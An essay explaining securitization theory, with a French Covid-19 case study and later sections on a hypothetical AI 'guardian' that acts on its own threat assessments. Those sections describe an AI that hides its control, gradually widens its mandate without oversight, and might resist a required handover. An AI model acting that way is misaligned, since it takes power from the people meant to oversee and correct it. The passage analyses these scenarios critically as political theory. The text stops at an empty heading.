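# Securitization theory: how claims of existential threat license control

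## What the Copenhagen School means by securitization

Securitization is the process by which a community comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside the ordinary rules. The idea comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. Wæver introduced it in a 1989 working paper and developed it in a 1995 book chapter, *Securitization and Desecuritization*. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's *Security* (1998) set out the full theory. Researchers have since applied it to migration, terrorism, epidemics and climate change, mostly outside the United States. Baele and Thomson note in *Securitization Theory* that it never became very popular there.

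Securitization theory is about how people come to treat something as a threat, and it leaves aside whether they are right to. In Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada's *Video Interview Barry Buzan*, Buzan pointed out that scientists know how often rocks of various sizes hit the Earth, that the technology to do something about it exists, and that any one person is more likely to die from an impact than in an aircraft. Yet nobody had securitized the danger, and he said he did not know why. Road accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, as Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) observes, but governments have cited terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

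### The quarrel over widening "security"

For most of the Cold War, scholars of security studied armies. Stephen Walt, who defended this traditional focus, defined the field as the study of the threat, use and control of military force, a definition quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka 2016). During the 1980s a growing number of writers objected that poverty, pollution or persecution harm people more often than foreign armies do. The peace researchers Johan Galtung and Jan Øberg proposed basing the concept of security on four human needs: survival, development, freedom and identity. By the mid-1990s the broader view had reached the United Nations. *Against security*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, recounts how a UN report divided "human security" into economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security, and how Secretary-General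 Boutros Boutros-Ghali wanted the term to cover people "in their homes, jobs and communities". Traditionalists replied that a field this broad would no longer be a distinct subject.

Wæver took neither side. He distinguished two ways of widening the concept of security and objected to only one of them. Some wideners added individuals and humankind to the state as things that need securing. Individuals have every kind of need, and almost anything can threaten some need, so security grows until "it encompasses the whole social and political agenda". Wæver thought this would do harm as well as muddle the concept. The word "security" is historically associated with national defence, so a campaigner who calls pollution a security problem invites the state to take charge of it and to look for an enemy. The wideners had kept the old assumption that more security is always better, which Wæver thought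 they should drop.

He accepted that the state could remain the thing under threat and that the threat could come from any source, provided that the problem still had the features of a security problem: urgency, a state that claims extraordinary means, and a danger that could stop the political community from dealing with anything else. His test was whether the challenge decides if the state is "to be or not to be". This also explains why security claims take priority over other issues, since a state that falls can't deal with any of them.

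Wæver's model case was Eastern Europe during the Cold War. Communist regimes linked public order to the survival of the system, so they could treat almost any contact between their societies and the West as a security matter and block it by whatever means they had. Western supporters of détente spent two decades trying to return these contacts to ordinary diplomacy and trade. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!", and the school has since preferred normal politics, in which issues are handled through the usual open procedures.

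In 1995 Wæver still insisted that security refers to the state, and he dismissed "global security" as an unclear term. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde dropped that restriction three years later. Without this change, the theory would have explained little about claims made on behalf of humanity.

### From utterance to emergency powers

The Copenhagen School holds that a certain kind of speech makes something a security problem. In his 1955 lectures *How to Do Things with Words*, the philosopher John L. Austin had pointed out that some sentences perform an action instead of describing one. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is getting married. Such sentences are neither true nor false, but they can succeed or fail depending on what Austin called felicity conditions. At a wedding, the official must have the right to marry people, and neither partner may already have a spouse. Austin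 also distinguished three layers in any utterance. When someone shouts "Fire!" in a theatre, the words are the locution, the warning they give is the illocution, and the rush for the doors that they cause is the perlocution.

Wæver argued that a state representative who uses the word "security" moves a development into a special category and claims "a special right" to use any means necessary to stop it. A speaker can make the same claim without the word, by talking about war, survival or catastrophe.

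In the 1998 version of the theory, a securitizing actor declares that something threatens the survival of a referent object. The actor is typically a government or other body with authority, though it may be a lobby or pressure group. The referent object is something that people value and that has, in the book's phrase, "a legitimate claim to survival". Later literature often calls the source of the threat the "referent subject". The actor's declaration is a securitizing move, and the issue is securitized only if an audience accepts both the description of the threat and the need for an unusual response. The actor can then take exceptional measures that the ordinary rules would forbid.

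The 1995 and 1998 versions do not fit together perfectly. In the 1995 version, the utterance itself securitizes an issue, just as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The 1998 book requires that an audience be convinced. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how talk of weapons of mass destruction operates, objects that this makes securitization more like Austin's perlocution, an act defined by its effect on listeners. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, found both accounts on a single page of the 1998 book and concluded that they belong to two fairly separate theories. In practice, a dictator could securitize an issue under the earlier version simply by speaking from the right position, but under the later one he would need somebody's assent, and scholars still dispute whose.

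Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde placed every public issue in one of three categories. A non-politicized issue is one that the state does not deal with and the public does not argue about. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments make decisions and spend money on it, and people can debate and contest what they do. A securitized issue is handled through emergency measures instead of those procedures. Issues can move between categories in either direction, and their subject matter does not determine which category they are in. Denmark's dispatch of peacekeepers to Bosnia was military, but Buzan told Foreign Affairs and International Trade Canada that for Denmark it was ordinary foreign policy. He looks for an existential threat to something highly valued, followed by a call for emergency action. He said Wæver calls this "panic politics".

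The same sequence can occur in five sectors, and the typical referent object differs from one to the next:

- military: the state and its territory
- political: sovereignty, a form of government or a ruling ideology
- economic: a whole economy, or one industry
- societal: a collective identity, such as a nation or a religious community
- environmental: anything from a single species or local ecosystem to the planet's climate

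By sorting threats this way, the Copenhagen School could include the wideners' topics and still keep a criterion for what counts as security, namely the form of the claim and what it licenses.

Securitizing moves often fail, and the book names three conditions that help them succeed, modelled on Austin's felicity conditions. First, the speaker has to follow the grammar of security, which Stritzel summarizes as survival, urgency and priority of action. Second, the audience has to see the speaker as holding a position of authority. Third, some threats are easier to present convincingly than others. Tanks massed on a border need almost no argument, unlike a slow rise in sea level. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee acceptance. American leaders had authority, the right vocabulary and an armed enemy in Vietnam, but the public eventually stopped believing that the threat justified the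 war.

### A worked example: Covid-19 in March 2020

The first French lockdown illustrates each of these terms. At the start of 2020, the new coronavirus was barely a political issue in France. President Emmanuel Macron said that for some people it had been a distant idea. By early March it was thoroughly politicized. Ministers, party leaders and scientists debated whether to hold municipal elections and agreed to go ahead with the first round on 15 March. The government was already closing schools and restaurants.

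Macron (2020) made the securitizing move on television the next evening. In *Adresse aux Français du Président de la République Emmanuel Macron*, he said "we are at war" six times, called for a "general mobilization" and declared that nothing must divert the government and parliament from the fight. He was the securitizing actor, and the virus was the source of threat. The referent object was the French population, its hospitals and, in the more solemn passages, the Nation.

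Wæver argued in 1995 that security is traditionally a contest between wills, in which one side tries to impose itself on another, and that environmental damage fits the concept badly because nobody intends it. A virus has no intentions either, but Macron described it as an opponent. He conceded that France was fighting neither an army nor another nation, then said that "the enemy is there, invisible, elusive", and advancing. Baele and Rousseau, in *At War or Saving Lives?*, a study of leaders' language in the pandemic, list personification among the standard devices of securitizing speech, because it gives an abstract danger a shape that listeners can picture.

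Macron's audiences included the public, party leaders and parliament. His war vocabulary was meant to "provoke a shock" among people who had not yet grasped the situation, according to AFP's *Macron en chef de guerre martial et prudent* (2020). The far-right leader Marine Le Pen complained that the president had been unclear, but she backed a strict lockdown on the Italian model as the only way to limit the epidemic. Presenting the emergency bill on 18 March, Philippe (2020), in *Discours de M. Édouard Philippe, Premier ministre*, asked parliament, the only audience with a formal vote, for the power to legislate by ordinance in many fields. He acknowledged that the government did not yet know every measure it would need to handle the effects of the lockdown. The Senate thought the bill gave the prime minister too much leeway to restrict basic freedoms. Negotiators from the two chambers settled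 on a safeguard clause, as the Assemblée nationale's *Séance du 22 mars 2020* (2020) shows, and parliament passed the law on 23 March.

Under the exceptional measures, from noon on 17 March people could leave home only for necessary trips, such as shopping, medical care, work they could not do remotely, and a little exercise. Macron postponed the second round of the elections, announced a 30-day closure of Europe's outer borders to travellers from elsewhere, and suspended all reforms in progress. The new statute, *LOI n° 2020-290 du 23 mars 2020* (Légifrance, 2020), then allowed the prime minister to restrict movement and confine people to their homes by decree, solely to protect public health. Gelblat and Marguet (2020), in *État d'urgence sanitaire*, regard this strengthening of the prime minister's police powers as the main effect of the new "state of health emergency". Article 4 of the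 statute declared the emergency for two months and allowed only parliament to extend it.

All three helping conditions were present. The speech followed the grammar of security closely. The speaker was a head of state who could point to scientific advice, and he had consulted the presidents of both chambers beforehand. The threat was visible, with intensive-care wards in eastern France filling up. But the order of events fits less well with the theory's sequence of move, acceptance and measures. The lockdown began less than a day after the speech, six days before parliament voted. If parliament was the audience that counted, the measures came before the acceptance.

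The word "war" should also not be given too much weight, because a leader can call something a war and still speak about it mostly in fairly ordinary language. Guéguin argues in *Never let a good crisis go to waste* that French policymakers chose to construct Covid-19 as a security issue instead of a health crisis, and framed it as they had framed terrorism in 2015. That seems overstated for this speech, much of which consists of advice on hygiene, thanks to nurses and promises of credit for businesses. Baele and Rousseau give a more general reason for caution. They compared the early pandemic speeches of Donald Trump and Boris Johnson, partly by measuring how often each used 222 security terms. These terms were surprisingly rare overall in both countries, but consistently more frequent in Britain, where Johnson talked mostly about saving lives, than in the United States, where Trump relied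 on the war metaphor.

The usual contrast is Sweden, where Prime Minister Stefan Löfven addressed the country on 22 March 2020, six days after Macron. Löfven said that lives, health and jobs were under threat, but he did not declare war. He asked adults to behave like adults, avoid spreading panic and take responsibility for one another. Sweden's measures were also milder. Primary schools and restaurants stayed open, and the authorities relied largely on recommendations, with a few bans, such as one on gatherings of more than 50 people.

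Milder words went with milder measures, as the theory would predict, but this is weak evidence that the words made the difference. Sweden's constitution has no provision for a state of emergency in peacetime, and the country's public health agency has a good deal of independence from ministers. A Swedish prime minister giving a speech like Macron's would therefore have had fewer powers to claim than Macron did.

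### Agenda-setting and framing

Governments and newspapers push issues up the agenda every day, usually without securitizing them. Agenda-setting, an idea Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw made famous with a 1972 study of news coverage and voters in an American presidential campaign, concerns which issues people think about. France's pension reform had been near the top of the national agenda all winter, with long strikes against it, but it remained a politicized issue because people fought over it by the usual means. Macron suspended it in the same speech in which he declared war on the virus. Both issues had the country's attention, but only the virus came with a claim that everything else must wait and the usual rules must bend.

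Framing theory is a closer rival. The political communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, to promote a particular view of a problem, its cause, its moral character and its remedy. A securitizing move does all of that, and some critics have concluded that the Copenhagen School renamed something communication researchers already understood. Scott Watson argued in the journal *Millennium* in 2012 for bringing the two literatures together, and Vultee's *Securitization as a Theory of Media Effects* (2007) had already treated securitization as a contest over how news media frame political violence. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka accept much of this criticism. They write that Michel Foucault's studies of delinquency, sociologists' work on the "construction of social problems" and research on propaganda and framing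 had all examined much the same process under other names, well before or alongside the Copenhagen School.

Framing theory seems to explain the language of securitization as well as securitization theory does, and perhaps better. It has established methods for coding and counting, whereas the 1998 book never specified what "the rhetoric of existential threat" looks like in a text. To measure securitizing language, Baele and Rousseau needed to borrow from research that treats it simply as a framing narrative of greater or lesser intensity.

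In framing theory, a frame can recommend any remedy, from a tax credit to martial law, and remedies that break the rules are not a special case. The Copenhagen School's whole subject is who claimed a right to act outside normal politics, who granted it, and what the claimants then did with it. In the French case, even a perfect analysis of the six declarations of war would leave out the Senate's objection, the safeguard clause and the two-month limit. A word count would not have predicted the American and British lockdowns either, because both leaders used the language of security sparingly. This is also a problem for the Copenhagen School, which put so much weight on speech.

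### The AI guardian

Wæver quotes a passage from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* in which the sovereign, who must keep the peace, also has the right to judge what threatens it and how to respond. Wæver thought that any such power invites self-serving use, and that nobody can entirely prevent this. The AI guardian thought experiment gives this power to a machine. An AI guardian is a hypothetical advanced AI system with a standing task of protecting humanity from catastrophe and the power to act on its own threat assessments. The definition leaves open who builds the system, how intelligent it is and whether its intentions are good. An AI that only warns officials about pandemics does not qualify, because it lacks the power to act. Nor does a missile-defence system that fires without human approval, because somebody else has decided in advance what counts as a threat.

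In a 2011 essay and a longer 2012 paper, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether humanity should build an "AI nanny". He imagined a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots, that would hold off dangerous technologies until humanity understood them better. He also proposed that the nanny be strongly inhibited from rewriting its own goals and from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it in advance, and that it be required to hand over control within 200 years.

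In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark described a less visible AI guardian than Goertzel's nanny. His "protector god" is a nearly all-knowing and all-powerful AI that looks after human happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own fate. It hides so well that many doubt it exists. Goertzel's nanny acts in public and has at least a notional audience for securitization, the majority whose opposition would restrain it. The protector god never makes a threat claim to anyone, so nobody can accept or refuse one.

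AI companies are publicly arguing over whether people should hand decisions to very capable AI. *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will cede decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any person), and in many cases should. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic said that it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

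None of them was discussing a guardian in particular, but Amodei's distinction is useful for thinking about one. A car's task ends at the destination, but a guardian's task of protecting humanity from catastrophe has no such end point, because its scope depends on what the guardian judges to be a catastrophe in the making. If the system counts only engineered plagues and nuclear war, it may leave most of social life alone. If it also counts whatever might lead to them (research, trade, political unrest, attempts to switch it off), its task starts to look like government. The first question about such a guardian is therefore whether it would treat more and more domains as existential threats, as Wæver feared the wideners would, and the second is who, if anyone, could contest its claims.

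## Existential threats and exceptional measures

Both questions depend on what anyone gains by calling something a threat to survival. For Wæver, the gain is a "special right" to use whatever means are needed, including ones that the rules forbid. Suppose an interior minister wants to read private letters. Normally she has to win a vote, satisfy the courts and answer to the press. If people believe that the state will fall unless she reads the letters, these checks start to seem dispensable because they would disappear with the state, and people release her from them in exchange for protection.

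Wæver took the reasoning behind this exchange from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Clausewitz thought that going to war is a political decision, but that a government at war must fight by war's own logic, or it will fight badly and fail to achieve its political aim. Each side must expect the other to use all its force, so neither can safely hold back. Wæver argued that an economic or political contest has the same structure if the loser would stop being a sovereign state, and that restraint then looks just as foolish.

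Lawyers have long called the right of necessity *jus necessitatis*. A captain who throws another man's cargo overboard in a storm can plead that the ship would otherwise have sunk, but he must later persuade a judge that there was a storm. Wæver called security a *jus necessitatis* for threatened elites. They have an advantage over the captain because, in Wæver's 1995 account, "something is a security problem when the elites declare it to be so". He compared challenging them to playing against someone who can change the rules at any time.

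Wæver pointed out, however, that a ruler who invokes survival to stop one specific challenge risks his general authority. If the call fails, everyone can see that he is no longer in command. Wæver thought something like this happened in Eastern Europe in 1989. The communist regimes had long lacked public legitimacy, and had survived earlier crises by sacrificing a leader and letting a new one call for order. By 1989 the elites themselves had lost confidence, and nobody wanted to make that call.

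### Hobbes and the right to judge

To support the special right, Wæver quotes a passage from *Leviathan* (1651), which Thomas Hobbes wrote during the English civil wars. In a single sentence, Hobbes derives a right to decide what endangers people from the task of protecting them. He starts from the purpose of government, the peace and defence of everyone, and adds the principle that "whosoever has right to the End, has right to the Means". A right to the means would be worth little if someone else could decide which means were necessary, so the sovereign must judge them. What is necessary depends on what hinders peace, so the sovereign must judge that too. Hobbes also lets the sovereign act "before hand", to prevent discord at home and hostility from abroad, as well as afterwards, to restore a peace already lost.

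Hobbes wanted the sovereign alone to judge threats. He thought that people without a government attack each other largely because each has to guess who is dangerous, and striking first is safer than guessing wrong. If subjects kept the right to make that judgement for themselves, the same war would return. He did allow disobedience in some cases. A person may resist someone who comes to kill him, even on the sovereign's orders, and the duty to obey ends when the sovereign can no longer protect. Neither exception lets subjects disobey merely because the danger the sovereign claims does not exist.

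The weak step is the inference that whoever has the task must also be the judge, because people routinely separate the two roles. A surgeon removes tumours, but a pathologist examines the tissue and determines whether it is a tumour. In March 2020 the French government ran the lockdown, but only parliament could extend the state of emergency past two months. Hobbes would answer that somebody must have the last word when the two disagree, and that whoever has it is the real sovereign. He may be right about the last word, but a protector who usually needs a second judge's approval is still much weaker than the one he describes.

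Hobbes and Wæver also differ on a point that matters for the AI guardian. In Wæver's account, the state has to claim its special right through speech in each case, while Hobbes's sovereign always holds that right as part of the role.

### Whether the threat is real

This exchange does not depend on whether the danger exists, which was the main question in an older tradition of security studies. In the 1950s the political scientist Arnold Wolfers distinguished objective security, the absence of threats, from subjective security, the absence of fear, and researchers went on to ask how well the two matched. In *The Politics of Insecurity*, Huysmans recalls a colleague in the early 1990s who wanted to study migration this way, by finding out whether the danger was real or imagined. The plan made Huysmans uneasy whatever the answer, because even proving that refugees are harmless means discussing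 them as a possible danger. A humanitarian approach leaves room for compassion, or for treating refugees as holders of rights.

Huysmans worried about how research affects the people it studies. Wæver had a different reason for setting aside the question of whether a threat is real. Observers often accuse governments of presenting class interests as national security, which assumes that an authentic national security exists and that the observer can identify it. Wæver thought that all attempts to define people's objective interests had failed. A researcher can still establish who said what, who agreed and what happened next without settling whether the danger was real. That question is also hard to answer in practice, because when a government acts on a warning and nothing happens, the warning may have been false or the action may have worked.

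Securitization theory allows that threats can be real. E-International Relations' *Climate Change, Environmental Security Studies and the Morality of Climate Security* quotes the security scholar Rita Floyd's definition of an objective existential threat as one that endangers survival "regardless of whether anyone has realized this". The essay counts large-scale climate change as one. The Copenhagen School can accept that such threats exist and still hold that they become security issues only when people treat them as such.

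Research on threat inflation, by contrast, has to compare claims about a threat with the actual threat. Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, who edited the 2009 book *American Foreign Policy and the Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. For the American "missile gap", this comparison eventually became possible. During the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy said that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead.

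Whether a threat claim is inflated is a separate question from whether it succeeds as a securitization. The inflated claim of a missile gap mostly helped to justify larger defence budgets, which Congress voted in the normal way, while an accurate warning can lead to emergency rule. Anyone who alleges inflation also has to identify a disinterested analysis to compare the claim with, which is hard to do at the time. In 1960, American intelligence agencies disagreed widely about the number of Soviet missiles.

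Critics of the Copenhagen School object that its theory cannot distinguish a warning from a pretext because it does not consider whether a threat is real. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in fourteen months, the best chance of deflecting it might be a nuclear explosion, which the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids in outer space. If the astronomers called for one anyway and governments agreed, this would be a textbook securitization, with humanity as the referent object and breaking the treaty as the exceptional measure. If governments ignored them, there would be no securitization, even though the asteroid would still be on course to hit the Earth.

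One historical example of an invented conspiracy is the case against a group of Kremlin doctors, most of them Jewish. In January 1953 the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* accused them of murdering Soviet leaders for foreign intelligence services. The security police had arrested the doctors and beaten confessions out of some of them. Stalin died in March, and a month later his successors admitted that there had been no plot.

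Under securitization theory's definitions, the astronomers and *Pravda* performed the same kind of act by presenting something as an existential threat. The doctors' plot is the better example if security is a contest between wills, as Wæver held in 1995, because the doctors allegedly had malicious intentions and an asteroid has no will.

Securitization theory does not judge whether a threat is real, so it cannot tell a minister which of two warnings to believe. It was never meant to, so that alone is not a strong criticism. The objection is stronger when the theory is used to explain why some claims succeed. The Copenhagen School accepts that some threats are easier to present convincingly than others, and one reason is evidence. Observatories in several countries can work out an asteroid's orbit from their own measurements. The evidence for the doctors' plot consisted of confessions that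 the police had obtained in secret, and anyone who doubted them risked becoming a suspect. An analyst who does not judge whether a claim is true can still ask whether outsiders were able to check it before the exceptional measures began. Some true warnings would fail that test, and some false ones would pass it for a while, but pretexts should fail it more often.

### Carl Schmitt and the exception

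When nobody can check a claim, whoever makes it has the final say. The German jurist Carl Schmitt thought that every state depends on somebody having that final say. Owen, in *Details, Details, Details*, quotes the formula from Schmitt's *Political Theology* (1922), "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". Schmitt reasoned that no constitution can list every emergency in advance, so someone has to decide when the ordinary law no longer fits the situation and what to do about it. For Schmitt, that person is sovereign, regardless of the constitution. He tied this definition to the "borderline case" and expressly not to routine. Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and the following year published a legal defence of Hitler's political killings, which makes it awkward for a theory to draw on his work.

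*Words, Images, Enemies*, a 2003 article by Michael C. Williams, traced the Copenhagen School's debt to Carl Schmitt. For Schmitt, no subject is political by nature. A religious or economic quarrel becomes political when it grows intense enough to divide people into friends and enemies. The Copenhagen School similarly defines security by the form and intensity of a claim rather than its subject matter, and in both accounts the result is a decision no longer bound by the rules. Williams did not conclude that the school shares Schmitt's politics. A securitizing move is addressed to other people, who can ask for reasons, and he thought this commits the theory to a kind of public argument that Schmitt despised.

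Huysmans reads Schmitt more closely and is less reassured. He finds two ideas in *The Concept of the Political* (1932). The first is that politics is one sector of life among others. Economics separates the profitable from the unprofitable, morality separates good from evil, and politics separates friends from enemies, who need not be wicked or ugly. The second is that enmity is the most intense possible division, and a community that faces an enemy subordinates everything else to its own unity. Huysmans sees both in the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first appears in the work of security professionals, who fought in Afghanistan and traced terrorists' money. The second appears in the need to affirm national unity, which left less room for criticism. He quotes the journalist Jonathan Steele, who found New York, normally a loud and argumentative city, "tiptoeing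 around in whispers" eight months later.

Huysmans concludes that every claim about survival carries some of this second idea, and that scholars who write about politics in the language of survival help spread it. He wants them to describe security within a more pluralist picture of politics, in which a community can stay united without an enemy.

The Copenhagen School rejects Schmitt's values. Schmitt thought that a world without enemies would be a world without politics, while Wæver wanted fewer issues treated as security matters so that more could be handled through politics. McDonald (2008) notes in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the school has continued to regard securitization as a failure of normal politics, though its later work emphasizes this less. But the school's 1995 account of how securitization works gives the elite nearly the same role as Schmitt's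 sovereign. The school moved away from Schmitt in 1998 by requiring that an audience accept the claim of threat, because a decision that others can refuse is not sovereign in Schmitt's sense. How far the school's account differs from Schmitt's therefore depends on how free the audience is to refuse.

### Security as routine

States do much in the name of security without a dramatic moment of decision. McDonald criticizes securitization theory for looking only at the moment when a leader intervenes, although a sense of threat can build up gradually. He adds that bureaucratic practices help create this sense of threat, as well as carrying out what a speech has announced. The French political sociologist Didier Bigo and the researchers around him, known as the Paris School, developed an account of security from this observation. They study police officers, border guards, intelligence analysts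 and their databases more than presidents.

Huysmans gives a British example of how securitization can work without any claim of threat. In July 2004 the Home Office announced a five-year plan whose priorities included more community support officers, electronic tagging, fixed-penalty notices, lower asylum costs, and electronic surveillance at ports to catch terrorists and illegal immigrants. The ministry did not describe asylum seekers as a threat to Britain in this list, but Huysmans argues that placing asylum among measures against crime and terrorism was enough to make it look like a security matter. He admits that a more innocent reading, in which the ministry was just listing its responsibilities, "has a lot going for it".

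Bigo describes a security continuum in which terrorism, organized crime, border control, migration and asylum sit on one scale, so that worry about terrorism spreads to asylum. This happens largely because officials who have earned trust by fighting terrorists or counterfeiters keep that authority when they turn to people who cross borders or to political activists. Their agencies also compete for money and for the right to say what is dangerous, so each has a reason to show that its methods suit other problems.

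Databases make such transfers easy. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, began operating in 2003 for the administrative purpose of establishing which country should handle an application. Since 2015, police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, have been able to search it when investigating terrorism and other serious crimes. The fingerprints had already been collected and the police had a use for them, so lawmakers could allow this by changing a regulation, without any leader declaring asylum seekers an existential threat. Bigo writes in the journal *Foucault Studies* that policies of this kind rest on systematic suspicion of particular categories of people, and that the list of categories is "growing to include everyone". In his view, these policies produce lists of "persons of interest" without showing whether any dangerous change is under way.

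The Paris School's account explains much that the Copenhagen School misses, but it leaves unclear where security stops. EU lawmakers opened Eurodac to the police through the usual legislative procedure, with debates and votes, which is what the Copenhagen School means by normal politics. If that counts as security, so might a large part of public administration. Dramatic claims also still matter. The attacks of September 2001 brought emergency legislation and a "war on terrorism" that routine administration could not have started. Huysmans wants to account for both dramatic claims and routine practices. He argues that leaders presented the attacks as a complete break, but their response relied on equipment, habits and rivalries between agencies that were already in place.

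### Threats and risks

A border agency that checks every traveller is managing the chance that one of them is dangerous, rather than repelling an attacker. By 2012 several writers had concluded that risk had in effect become the new security, and that governments were making exceptional measures permanent and using them against hypothetical dangers. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) argued that this view stretched the idea of securitization too far. He proposed a separate concept, riskification, for treating an issue as a source of possible future harm to be managed continuously.

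Corry distinguishes threats from risks by the kind of cause involved. A threat is a direct cause of harm, while a risk lies in the conditions that make harm possible, which he calls constitutive causes. An arsonist is a threat to a town, for example, whereas closely packed wooden houses are a risk. The threat ends when the police catch the arsonist, but the risk remains, so the town always needs building codes, inspections and a fire brigade. Corry calls this ongoing management of risk "second-order" security politics and associates it with long-term precaution. He regards it as distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers.

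Astronomers generally treat a possible asteroid impact as a probability to estimate and update. In February 2025 NASA put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1 per cent. Observatories took more measurements, and within a week NASA had lowered its estimate to close to zero, without anyone declaring an emergency.

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) compares threat, risk and normal politics, adapting a scheme by Rhinard and colleagues. The table below is based on the paper's comparison, with the asteroid added as an illustration.

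| | Threat (securitization) | Risk (riskification) | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers present the issue | Direct harm to the survival of something valued | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something people can measure, adjust and govern |
| Aim | Defend the referent object against an outside danger | Govern the referent object better and make it more resilient | Get the most benefit by weighing one good against another |
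| What this justifies | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromises |
| Asteroid example | One will hit in fourteen months, so break the treaty and use a nuclear device | One might hit some day, so search the sky and keep a deflection craft ready | Telescopes compete with hospitals and schools for money |

People defend a referent object against a threat from outside it, but they reduce a risk by changing the referent object itself, as when a town rebuilds its houses in brick.

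Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the treatment of an issue as a risk "risk-based securitization", but Corry would not call it securitization at all. They used the comparison to code 25 texts about AI by American government bodies, scientific organizations, experts and news media. The code for "risk" appeared about three times as often as the one for "threat". But "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" only 7 times, while "control" appeared with them 106 and 14 times. Both therefore appeared with "risk" even more often than its greater frequency would predict. The sample is small and hand-picked, and "control" can mean many things, but these figures are evidence against the assumption that people who want more control must talk about threats.

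Climate politics suggests that the language of existential threat and the language of risk can also work together. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) finds plenty of apocalyptic imagery in global climate debates, but few exceptional measures. The usual result is more risk management. The article argues that claims of catastrophe make this day-to-day management possible and legitimate. If that is right, Corry's distinction holds for individual statements, but a system of control can rest on both kinds.

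### A guardian that never declares an emergency

Suppose governments create an AI guardian whose standing tasks include preventing engineered pandemics, and give it authority over the companies that make DNA to order. In its first year it blocks orders that match known pathogens. It then holds back harmless-looking orders that a customer could combine into something dangerous. Later it delays shipments to laboratories whose publications resemble steps towards a weapon, and eventually it stops the sale of machines that would let laboratories make their own DNA. Each change is modest and comes with a risk estimate. The guardian never announces that humanity's survival is at stake, because everyone already knew that when governments set it up.

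A scholar of the Copenhagen School would struggle to find a securitizing move in this story after the first day. The best candidate is the founding of the guardian, when the governments must have accepted some claim that ordinary institutions could not keep humanity alive. Perhaps it was a version of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, on which some future invention could devastate civilization unless policing becomes far stronger. The governments released the guardian from the rules in exchange for protection. Afterwards the guardian does not need to ask for permission again, because its mandate already covers what it does. It resembles Hobbes's sovereign, whose office includes the right to judge, more than it resembles Macron in March 2020.

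It also avoids the risk Wæver described, that a ruler who calls for order may get no response, as the communist elites feared in 1989. A guardian that adjusts a screening threshold makes no such call, so people never get the chance to visibly ignore it.

The Paris School describes the guardian's daily work well. The guardian would sort people and orders into categories, draw on large databases and rely on expertise that outsiders could hardly match. It might put a laboratory on a list of interest even though no official had ever called the laboratory dangerous. The school's account of motives fits the guardian less well. In Bigo's account, security grows partly because rival agencies want money and standing, but a single guardian may have no rivals and no career. A similar incentive could arise if its designers rewarded it for every danger it reported.

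Corry's concept of riskification best fits a guardian with a standing mandate. A system that must prevent catastrophes cannot wait for an attacker to appear, because one successful attack might be final. It has to act on the conditions that would make an attack possible, such as cheap machines, published methods and skilled people, which Corry would call constitutive causes. It would naturally frame its decisions in terms of probabilities and safety margins, and its work would never end because those conditions never go away. It would also govern what it protects, since humanity supplies the laboratories, the skills and the possible culprits.

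Riskification, however, leaves out the guardian's power. Aviation regulators and food inspectors also manage risk, but few people fear them as sovereigns because legislatures can overrule them. An AI guardian can by definition act on its own threat assessments. Its precautions might be as harsh as any emergency measure but harder to notice and to end. The French lockdown began with a televised speech, and the state of emergency that followed had an expiry date. If a guardian blocks a biologist's order without telling her, she has no announcement to dispute and no expiry date to wait for. The closest existing parallel is therefore the pattern that *Politics for the day after tomorrow* finds in climate politics, where claims of catastrophe support routine management, although climate officials have nothing like a guardian's power to act alone.

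The guardian would again need to claim an emergency if it faced a rule that its mandate did not allow it to bend. Goertzel's requirement that his AI nanny hand over control within 200 years is such a rule, and a ban on searching laboratories without a warrant would be a more modest one. A guardian that judged the handover too dangerous would have to break the rule or ask people for an extension, which they could refuse. Designers who want to know when their guardian is claiming a special right therefore have a reason to write fixed limits into its mandate. Emergencies could still arise, but the guardian could no longer present every new power as ordinary risk management.

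## The audience that must accept the claim

Versions of securitization theory differ on whether a guardian that wants to exceed its mandate needs anyone else's agreement. In Wæver's 1995 account, declaring a threat is enough. The 1998 book also requires an audience to accept the claim, and only that requirement gives other people a chance to stop the speaker.

The audience was a late addition to the theory. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, cites Stritzel's observation that the Copenhagen School's publications before 1998 do not mention it. She argues that most scholars of securitization disapprove of the practice, and that they insist on audience acceptance because it reduces the number of cases they have to recognize. Most other critics have kept the audience and tried to define more exactly who belongs to it.

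### Publics, parliaments and experts

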